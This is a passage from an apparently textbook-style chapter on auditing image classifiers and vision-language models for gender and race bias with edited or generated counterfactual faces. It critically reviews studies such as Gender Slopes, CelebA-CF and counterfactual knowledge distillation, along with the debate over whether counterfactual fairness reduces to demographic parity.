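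Because an edit could fail, five people rated every image on each attribute, and the team treated these ratings, not the generator's settings, as the truth. For example, the annotators saw one face as male although the generator was supposed to make it female. The team dropped faces that looked fake or ambiguous, and then those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 of the 8,000 images. Including ratings of the images used to find the directions, the team collected about 520,000 ratings online in roughly ten hours.

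In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial classifiers misidentified the gender of dark-skinned women far more often than that of other groups. They tested the classifiers on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of parliamentarians from Scandinavia and Africa. Balakrishnan and colleagues re-examined this well-known result by training two gender classifiers of their own. They found the same pattern on their copy of the benchmark, but on the transects, skin tone made no consistent difference to the error rates. Both classifiers made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. Age, facial hair and make-up also affected the error rates.

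Almost none of the light-skinned women in the benchmark have short hair, so it is hard to separate the effect of hair length from that of skin tone. Suppose a classifier misidentifies 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. If 80% of the dark-skinned women and 10% of the light-skinned women have short hair, the error rate is 16.4% for dark-skinned women and 3.8% for light-skinned women.

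The two results are compatible. The benchmark shows which people the classifier gets wrong, and those errors matter to them whatever the cause. The transects are meant to show what would change the classifier's answer, and they suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data, not just more dark-skinned women.

The finding about skin tone has a weakness that the team discovered too late to fix. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had annotated. If earrings make the classifiers more likely to label a face as a woman, they would make fewer errors on these faces than they would without the earrings, which could hide a real effect of skin tone. The generator also often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may be why longer hair didn't seem to cause errors for men. The experiment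 is still good evidence that hair affects errors for women, but it is weaker evidence that skin tone has no effect.

### Face recognition with invented people

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended this approach to models that decide whether two pictures show the same person. They started with 100 generated faces and made six versions of each (Black, East Asian and White, each male and female), for a total of 600 invented people. They then varied each person's pose, lighting, expression and age to produce 10,200 images.

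From these they formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and sex. There is no real person behind a generated face, so the team used human judgments as the ground truth. Nine annotators rated each pair, and the team dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five. The whole study used 555,000 ratings.

A flip rate between races would make little sense here, because changing a face's race usually makes it look like someone else. The team instead compared groups on two kinds of error: failing to match two pictures of the same person, and matching pictures of different people. All three models made the fewest errors on White faces. When age varied, all three did worst on Black men, and when pose varied, one did much worse on Black women.

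Faulty images could also produce such a result. If the generator draws Black faces with less variety than White ones, its images of different Black people will look alike, and we would wrongly blame the recognition model. The annotators should catch this, and their similarity ratings did not differ significantly between groups. But people tend to be better at recognising faces from their own group, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world.

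They also used labels from another face classifier to find their directions for race and sex. Balakrishnan and colleagues had generally avoided this because any confusion between attributes in that classifier would carry over into the edits.

### Separating the attribute with an encoder and a decoder

In an encoder-decoder network, the encoder E turns a photograph x into a code E(x). The decoder D rebuilds the photograph from that code and a separate number a for the attribute, here sex, so that D(E(x), a) is close to x. During training, another network learns to predict a from the code, and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. If this works, the code contains no information about sex, and the tester can change a while keeping the code fixed.

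However, if most smiling people in the training photographs are women, the number for sex may also control the smile. Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, therefore gave the decoder separate numbers for attributes such as smiling and age and held them fixed. They also pasted only the changes to facial skin into the original photograph. Limiting the edit in this way makes it easy to describe, but it can put a masculine face under a woman's hairstyle, and it measures only the effect of the face.

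They collected photographs by searching for 129 occupations, and gave the edited versions to image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. To test the effect of sex, they made seven versions of each face, from −2 (most feminine) to 2 (most masculine). For each label, they divided the share of images that received it at each level by the share at the neutral level, 0, and fitted a straight line to these ratios.

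Google's slope for "nurse" was −0.073. If 10% of neutral faces receive that label, about 10.7% of faces at −1 and 9.3% of faces at 1 receive it. The table gives some of the other slopes.

| Service | More common for feminine faces | More common for masculine faces |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Fashion model, −0.262 | Engineer, 0.038 |
| Amazon | Nurse, −0.031 | Attorney, 0.113 |
| IBM | Anchorperson, −0.213 | Scientist, 0.254 |
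| Clarifai | Secretary, −0.273 | Film director, 0.342 |

The services were generally less sensitive to race, with some large exceptions. IBM's label "President of the U.S.", for instance, had a slope of −0.367 towards Black faces.

These slopes are relative to how common a label is, so a steep slope can describe a small change in percentage points. If 1% of neutral faces receive the label "film director", the share rises from 0.66% at −1 to 1.34% at 1, a smaller difference than for "nurse" in the example above. The outermost levels go beyond the range of −1 to 1 used to train the network. Joo and Kärkkäinen did not compare their slopes with those for irrelevant edits, so it is hard to tell how much of a small slope comes from the editing.

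### Generators tied to a causal model

To carry a change such as ageing through to grey hair, Dash and colleagues attach a causal model of the labelled attributes to an encoder E and a generator G. The edited image is

x′ = G(E(x, a), a′),

where a is the person's original list of attributes and a′ is the list after the change has run through the causal model's equations. Even with the right graph and equations, the encoder loses details of the face, so an image rebuilt without any edit differs from the photograph. The team therefore compared the classifier's answer on each edited image with its answer on the rebuilt original.

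They tested an attractiveness classifier on 10,000 CelebA images, leaving out any that already had the attribute they were adding. The last column gives the share of labels that changed to "attractive" minus the share that changed from "attractive".

| Edit | Labels that flipped | Share of flips towards "attractive" | Net change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.9 |
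| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.1 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | +1.8 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | +15.8 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | +4.1 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | +16.4 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −2.0 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | +7.3 |

Brightening the image flipped more labels than any of the pale-skin edits did. A tester who reported only that pale skin and brown hair flip 18.6% of labels would have no grounds for saying that the classifier favours pale skin. The direction of the flips is much better evidence, because brightening pushed labels equally in both directions while paler skin pushed nearly all of them towards "attractive". (The paper's text gives the opposite direction for blond hair and pale skin, but this contradicts its own positive net change.)

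Dash and colleagues say that a classifier with a net change of zero is counterfactually fair. This is true for a single image but not for an average over many images, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Brightening the images, for example, flips nearly a fifth of the labels even though the net change is almost zero. A report should therefore give both the flip rate and the net change.

The team also retrained the classifier with a penalty for giving different outputs to the rebuilt and edited images. The net change fell from 15.9 to 3.2 points for black hair and pale skin, and accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. This shows that the classifier can learn to ignore this generator's edits, but not that it ignores complexion in real photographs.

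### Editing with written instructions

Newer programs edit a photograph according to a written instruction. Many are diffusion models, which add noise to a picture and then remove it step by step, with the instruction guiding each step. Adding more noise allows a larger change but preserves less of the original. The tester doesn't need to label or train anything, but she can't set each attribute separately, and the program may change someone's expression or apparent age when she asks only for a different race.

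Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, used an editor of this kind from Google. They started with 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. They made ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five races and two sexes, for a total of 480 images. They instructed the editor to change only the face, but allowed small changes to the hair where needed to make the face look natural. They then asked five vision-language models questions about the images.

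Their checks on the images were unusually thorough.

| Possible fault | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| The edit spread beyond the face | Average difference of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it |
| The face shows the wrong race or sex | A language model's labels matched the intended ones for 97.9% of a sample |
| The expression changed | 12.1% of images differed from the usual expression for that photograph |
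| The face does not match the body | Gap in guessed salary between men and women of 0.112 for matching images and 0.148 for mismatched ones |
| Answers change for no good reason | After mirroring, 82% of salary answers and 91% of education answers stayed the same |

Putting a woman's face on a photograph of a man leaves his body and clothes as they were, and this mismatch might affect a model's output. Chen and colleagues argue that the mismatch doesn't explain their results, because the salary gap remained when they kept only the images in which face and body matched. But that subset compares men from photographs of men with women from photographs of women, so their clothes, poses and possibly occupations differ again, which the edits were supposed to prevent. A better check would be to edit the body and clothes as well and see whether the gap changes.

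Mirroring the picture changed about 18% of the salary answers, so a similar flip rate between two races would mean little by itself.

The team also repeated one task with an editor from OpenAI, using 12 of the photographs. For GPT-5's salary guesses, the gender gap had the same direction with both editors in every occupation the team could compare. For Gemini and Qwen, the direction matched only half the time, as we would expect by chance. The size and direction of a gap in one occupation can therefore depend on the editor, and auditors who use only one should say so.

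In one task, the models were given two versions of the same photograph and had to pick the person with the higher income. They tended to choose men over women and often chose against Black women. But the prompt instructed them to approximate how people judge others by appearance, even if the judgement reflects a stereotype. The answers therefore show that the models can reproduce the stereotypes, but not that they would use them in a decision.

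In a test that more closely resembled a decision, the models recommended a salary from a photograph and a short biography. Across all six occupations, the effect of race was statistically clear for Llama 3.2 (p < 0.001) but not for GPT-5 (p = 0.055) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (p = 0.47). The effect of sex was not clear for any model. Effects in opposite directions can cancel in such a test, and Gemini showed a clear effect of race for cooks. Even so, the salary results are much weaker evidence of discrimination than the choices between pairs seem to provide.

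### Checking whether an edit can be undone

Human raters can miss small changes that affect a classifier. Some formal checks follow from the requirement that the person's background factors stay the same:

- No change: if the attribute keeps its actual value, the original image should come back, so G(E(x, a), a) = x.
- Target reached: if the tester sets the attribute to a new value, a measurement of the edited image x′ should give that value.
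- Undoing: if she then sets the attribute back, the original should return, so G(E(x′, a′), a) = x.

Dash and colleagues report versions of the first two. The average squared error of their rebuilt faces was 0.103, compared with 0.177 for the older network they had improved, so their faces were closer to the originals but not exact copies. They used handwritten digits to check whether edits reached their target, since a formula can measure stroke thickness. For edits that set the thickness to values such as 1, 3 and 5, the median error was 0.408 for their generator and 0.253 for an earlier one.

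The tester can apply the undoing check to an audit by running the classifier on the restored image. Suppose an applicant's photograph scores 6 and the edited copy scores 4. If the restored copy scores 5.8, the editing itself has done little damage. If it scores 4.5, much of the fall from 6 to 4 may come from the editing program rather than the change of sex.

An edit can fail this check even if every image looks plausible. For example, a program that draws new stubble whenever it makes a face masculine may not reproduce the original man's face. This is the image equivalent of redrawing a person's luck, and the tester has to decide whether details such as stubble should carry over.

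A program can also pass all three checks and still make the wrong edit. If it adds ten centimetres of hair whenever it makes a face feminine, and removes ten centimetres when it reverses the edit, it recovers the original image exactly. Only a comparison with the tester's list will show that the hair should have stayed the same.

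## Whether a counterfactually fair image classifier treats groups equally

An image classifier that passes a counterfactual audit gives the same output for a person when only their apparent sex changes. This implies that it treats men and women equally as groups only under some causal graphs, and researchers have disagreed about how common those graphs are.

### The claim that the two are basically the same

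Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two requirements are nearly equivalent, and offer a proof in each direction.

The first proof shows that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. It averages the definition of counterfactual fairness over everyone in a group. In the earlier example with X = 2A + U, the predictor 0.5U is counterfactually fair. If U has the same distribution in both groups, so does 0.5U, and the predictor satisfies demographic parity. If U were 1 point higher on average in group 1, the predictor would still be counterfactually fair, but group 1's average prediction would be 0.5 higher.

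Fawkes and colleagues doubt this independence assumption for selected samples such as law school applicants. Parity can also fail because a predictor uses something associated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. The earlier age-only risk score is counterfactually fair with respect to race, yet it labelled 44% of one group and 36% of the other as high risk. Silva (2024) makes this point with causal graphs in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva, who helped write the original definition, adds that it never required the list of protected attributes to include their causes, although the original paper's wording led others to think it did.

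Rosenblatt and Witter applied the two fair predictors of Kusner and colleagues, Fair K and Fair Add, to law school data. Fair K's predictions had similar distributions in all four groups defined by race and sex, but Fair Add's clearly differed because the residuals it uses were not independent of group. Silva replies that a predictor built on a wrong causal model was never counterfactually fair. On either view, a tester can conclude from the gap that the data contradict the model behind Fair Add.

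The first proof therefore gives a simple test when its assumption holds. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) applies the same reasoning to admissions. If nothing confounds gender with the decision, unequal admission rates are enough to reject counterfactual fairness. In the earlier example of a university with two departments, the rates of 41% for men and 31% for women would be enough to reject it under that assumption, even though both departments slightly favoured women.

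The second proof, from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness, is much weaker. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its output to be the person's background factor. A predictor that returns this factor gives the same output when A changes. Silva objects that the output isn't a background factor just because the proof labels it one.

The two models described earlier fit the same scores, but for someone in group 0 who scored 3, the first gives a counterfactual score of 5 and the second gives 9. The predictor 0.5(X − 2A) satisfies demographic parity under both models. However, changing her group leaves her prediction at 1.5 under the first model and raises it to 3.5 under the second.

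In a less contrived example from Silva, a predictor reports how many standard deviations a person's score is above her group's average. If scores are normally distributed in each group, predictions have the same distribution in every group. Let ρ be the correlation between people's actual scores and their counterfactual scores in the other group. Someone who scores 2 standard deviations above average in her own group would be expected to score 2ρ standard deviations above average in the other. Her prediction is certain to stay the same only if ρ = 1, and we cannot estimate ρ from any data because nobody belongs to both groups.

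Silva is right about this direction. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their result depends on being free to choose the causal model, and a tester who has to defend her model doesn't have that freedom. Generali Lince and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion: their version of counterfactual fairness, which compares people of equal ability, is stricter than parity overall.

### When it implies a different group criterion

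Demographic parity is not always the relevant comparison. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, also consider equalized odds and calibration. Calibration requires that, among people with the same prediction, the predicted outcome occurs equally often in every group. For example, if the classifier predicts that someone will repay a loan, the chance that she does must not depend on her race.

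Counterfactual fairness matches different criteria depending on why the protected attribute and the label are associated in the data. Anthis and Veitch checked three cases on the Adult data with a simulated protected attribute. The last three columns give the gap between groups for a counterfactually fair predictor.

| Source of the association | Example | Matching criterion | Parity gap | Odds gap | Calibration gap |
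|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute affects how the label is recorded | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | Demographic parity | −0.001 | 0.091 | −0.816 |
| The attribute and the label both affect who is in the data | Illness and wealth both make a lab test more likely | Equalized odds | 0.132 | −0.002 | 0.223 |
| The attribute and the features both affect who is in the data | Race and finances both affect who uses a bank | Calibration | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

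Suppose everyone who is ill gets the lab tests, but only rich people get them when healthy. All the poor people in the data are then ill, so a classifier that uses the test results will diagnose poor people as ill more often than rich people, which violates demographic parity. But ill people have the same test results whether they are rich or poor, so the classifier satisfies equalized odds.

These results need three assumptions. Nothing else in the model may cause the protected attribute or share a cause with it. Within each group, the features that the attribute affects must be independent of the label. Inferring counterfactual fairness from a group criterion also requires faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. Anthis and Veitch built their simulated data to fit the three cases, so the small gaps confirm the theorem but don't show that real data meet its assumptions.

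### Making CelebA-CF and LFW-CF

Jung and colleagues tested the connection on photographs, with sex as the protected attribute, in work presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. Their test photographs came from CelebA and LFW, two public collections of faces. The classifier had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. They instructed an image-editing program, InstructPix2Pix, to turn the women in the photographs into men and the men into women.

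| | CelebA-CF | LFW-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 720 | 632 |
| Pairs that at least three of five annotators marked correct | 230 | 144 |
| Remaining pairs in which sex changed correctly | 96.5% | 98.6% |
| Remaining pairs in which other features stayed the same | 96.0% | 93.8% |

The first five annotators worked from the list described earlier. It included make-up so that they wouldn't reject a pair just because the program had removed make-up. Five other people then checked the remaining pairs, which gave the percentages in the last two rows. The "other features" were blond hair, grey hair and smiling.

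For CelebA, the filter removed 57% of the edits that began with a woman and 80% of those that began with a man. Since the original photographs were balanced by sex, about two thirds of the surviving pairs must show a woman turned into a man, so the overall flip rate mostly reflects that change. The second group of annotators didn't rate hair length, which turned out to be important.

### A lower flip rate without a smaller gap

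Jung and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with two that also trained on edited copies of the training photographs. Augmentation simply adds the copies to the training data. Counterfactual pairing adds a penalty for treating the two pictures differently:

total loss = classification loss + λ × average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖².

Here x is a photograph, x′ is its edited copy, f gives the network's logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the logit for "blond" is 3 for the original and 1 for the copy, the penalty for that pair is 4. The team chose settings that gave the lowest flip rate on separate validation data without losing more than 2% of the ordinary classifier's accuracy.

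They measured group fairness by the equalized-odds gap, which is the largest difference in prediction rates between men and women with the same true label. For example, a classifier that recognises 90% of blond women and 43% of blond men as blond has a gap of at least 47 points.

| | Accuracy | Flip rate | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 |
| CelebA: augmentation | 95.41% | 4.65% | 44.71 |
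| CelebA: pairing | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 |
| LFW: ordinary | 90.85% | 18.06% | 7.66 |
| LFW: augmentation | 90.34% | 12.15% | 7.86 |
| LFW: pairing | 89.77% | 9.20% | 8.74 |

On CelebA, pairing removed three quarters of the flips, while the gap between men and women rose from 47.10 to 51.01. The rise may be due to chance, because the ordinary classifier's gap had a standard deviation of 5.57 across four training runs. But the gap clearly did not shrink along with the flip rate, so one can't be used to measure the other.

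Jung and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings on tabular data. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because Anthis and Veitch built their simulated data to fit the theorem, and Fair Add did not satisfy demographic parity on real tabular data.

### The role of hair length

Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of blond people with long hair and 40% of blond people with short hair, whatever their sex. Editing a woman's face without changing her hair never changes the classifier's output, so the flip rate is zero. But if 80% of the blond women and 20% of the blond men have long hair, the classifier recognises 84% of the women and 51% of the men, a gap of 33 percentage points.

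Jung and colleagues prove a limit on how large such a gap can be. Write x_Y for the part of the picture that shows the label and x_G for the part that shows hair length. For a counterfactually fair classifier,

|Pr(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − Pr(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ Pr(x_Y | Y = y) × max |Pr(Ŷ = y′ | x_Y, x_G) − Pr(Ŷ = y′ | x_Y, x_G′)|.

The sum is over all possible values of x_Y, and the maximum is over all pairs of hair lengths. In the example, the right-hand side is 95 − 40 = 55 points. The gap would be that large if all the blond women had long hair and all the blond men had short hair.

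The proof uses the same reasoning as the example. A counterfactually fair classifier can depend only on x_Y and x_G. Among people with the same label, x_Y has the same distribution for both sexes, so only hair length can create a gap. The gap is zero if the classifier doesn't use hair length, and may be large, but need not be, if it depends on hair length strongly.

The assumption about x_Y is doubtful for this task because short hair shows less blond colour, so the part of the picture that shows the label also depends on hair length. A classifier could miss blond men because too little of their hair is visible, without using hair length as a shortcut.

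The theorem also requires that sex doesn't cause hair length, so it applies only to the narrower, physical meaning of "sex" discussed earlier. Under the broader meaning, a classifier that responds to hair length isn't counterfactually fair.

To find out whether the classifiers used hair length, the team changed it in 160 photographs, 40 for each combination of sex and hair colour. They painted rough strokes by hand where hair should appear or disappear, and a diffusion model made the result look realistic. The change flipped 15.27% of the ordinary classifier's answers and 20.37% of those from the classifier trained with pairing, a difference of about eight photographs. The team did not measure how many answers an irrelevant edit would flip, and some answers may have flipped because changing hair length also changed how much blond hair was visible.

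The evidence from artificial images is stronger. Jung and colleagues added two kinds of distortion to photographs of animals and vehicles. Random noise stood in for sex and a change of contrast for hair length, so they knew that neither caused the other. When the two distortions strongly overlapped, changing the contrast flipped 21% of the ordinary classifier's answers and 41% after pairing. As they increased the overlap, pairing kept the flip rate for noise low, but the gap between groups grew.

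Jung and colleagues' explanation is that a network prevented from using one shortcut relies on another. They cite *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021), which found that when several cues are equally useful, networks tend to rely on simple ones, such as colour.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes a slightly different mechanism. Suppose a classifier gives 2 points for blond colour, adds 1.5 for a feminine face or subtracts 1.5 for a masculine one, and adds 3 for long hair or subtracts 3 for short. It answers "blond" if the total is positive. A blond woman with short hair gets 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, so she is correctly classified as blond. If training removes the points for the face, she gets −1 and is misclassified. Lengthening her hair now changes the answer, although the classifier gives hair length no more weight than before.

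This could explain why hair length flipped more answers, but not why the gap between the sexes stayed so large. Removing the points for the face moves blond men with short hair from −2.5 to −1, which brings the sexes closer together. Alavi's model assumes that shortcuts are unrelated among people with the same label, but hair length and sex are closely related. A network that can no longer use the face may therefore give hair length more weight, just as the lender's model used postcode in place of race.

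Other attributes, such as hats and fringes, may play the same role as hair length. Both are strongly associated with sex in CelebA. When the team trained probes on the paired classifier's features, the probes detected hats (73% accuracy) and fringes (68%) more accurately than long hair (65%). A probe can't show that the classifier uses these attributes, but they would be worth editing too.

### Learning from an ordinary classifier

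The remedy that Jung and colleagues propose is counterfactual knowledge distillation. In knowledge distillation, one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher.

1. Train an ordinary classifier to serve as the teacher.
2. Run the teacher on each training photograph and on its edited copy, and average the two outputs to get a target.
3. Train the student to predict the label while bringing its output for both pictures close to that target.
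4. Optionally, add the pairing penalty as well.

With f for the student's output and t for the target, the penalty in the third step is

½ × average of (‖f(x) − t‖² + ‖f(x′) − t‖²).

If the teacher's logit for "blond" is 3 for a woman's photograph and 1 for the edited copy, the student should give 2 for both. (For CelebA, the team used the features from the network's second-to-last layer instead of the logits.) Pairing alone requires only that the two outputs match, so the network can rely on hair length without limit. Distillation also sets the value of the shared output, and hair length affects that value only as much as it affects the teacher's outputs.

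| CelebA | Accuracy | Flip rate, sex | Flip rate, hair length | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 15.27% | 47.10 |
| Pairing | 94.10% | 2.53% | 20.37% | 51.01 |
| Distillation | 93.08% | 4.44% | 10.85% | 13.23 |

Distillation had a slightly higher flip rate than pairing but removed nearly three quarters of the gap. On LFW, it reduced the flip rate to 7.94% and the gap to 1.88. On CelebA, accuracy fell by 2.45 points, so the share of wrong answers rose from 4.5% to 6.9%. This drop was slightly more than the 2% loss the team had allowed on its validation data.

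Averaging the teacher's outputs seems to be essential. Combining pairing with standard distillation reduced the gap on CelebA only to 33.98. Averaging without the pairing penalty gave a gap of 14.11 and a flip rate of 4.31%, almost the same as the full method.

The method also depends on having a teacher that is less sensitive to hair length. With the classifier trained with pairing as the teacher, the gap on CelebA was 34.49. An ordinary classifier was a better teacher here but may not be elsewhere. On the artificial images, the ordinary classifier was less sensitive to contrast than the paired classifier only when the two distortions overlapped strongly. A developer should therefore first measure how much the teacher relies on hair length, which requires knowing that hair length is the feature to check.

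Some existing methods perform nearly as well as distillation on CelebA. One of them, feature matching, pushes the network's features towards the same distribution for men and women. Combined with augmentation, it reached a flip rate of 3.87% and a gap of 14.36, and its accuracy of 93.78% was higher than distillation's. Even without augmentation, it reduced the flip rate from 10.26% to 4.61%, although Jung and colleagues write that methods designed for group fairness have minimal impact on the flip rate. Their claim is roughly true on LFW, where distillation's advantage is also clearer, since feature matching with augmentation left a flip rate of 19.36%.

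### Small test sets and imperfect edits

A flip rate of 2.53% on CelebA-CF is about 6 of the 230 pairs, and 4.44% is about 10. The ranking of pairing and distillation therefore depends on a difference of about four pairs, although averaging over four training runs makes it somewhat more reliable than that suggests. Results for smaller groups are even less certain. Among the edited CelebA photographs alone, the equalized-odds gap was 15.92 for the ordinary classifier and 21.86 after distillation, the reverse of the order on the full test set.

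InstructPix2Pix made both the training copies and the test pairs. A classifier could learn to ignore the traces this program leaves in a picture, and would then have a lower flip rate on these test pairs than on pairs made with another editor. This objection does not apply to the large fall in the gap on unedited photographs.

The team also didn't filter the training copies, and some probably changed more than sex. If an edit turns a blond woman into a dark-haired man but keeps the label "blond", the classifier learns to ignore hair colour. Alavi shows that in an extreme case, with no noise in the training data, one such mistake among 1,000 examples can reduce accuracy in the worst-off group to zero. Distillation was more robust on the artificial images. When Jung and colleagues made 60% of the training pairs faulty, the gap rose from 7.30 to 14.94, still well below the ordinary classifier's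 27.46.

All the results on real photographs cover one protected attribute, which the team recorded as male or female, and one yes-or-no question for each photo collection. The team shows sample edits of age and skin colour but didn't test classifiers on them. They warn that a binary label can't represent the full range of sex characteristics, so a classifier with a low flip rate on these pairs may still treat people with a less typical mix of features differently.
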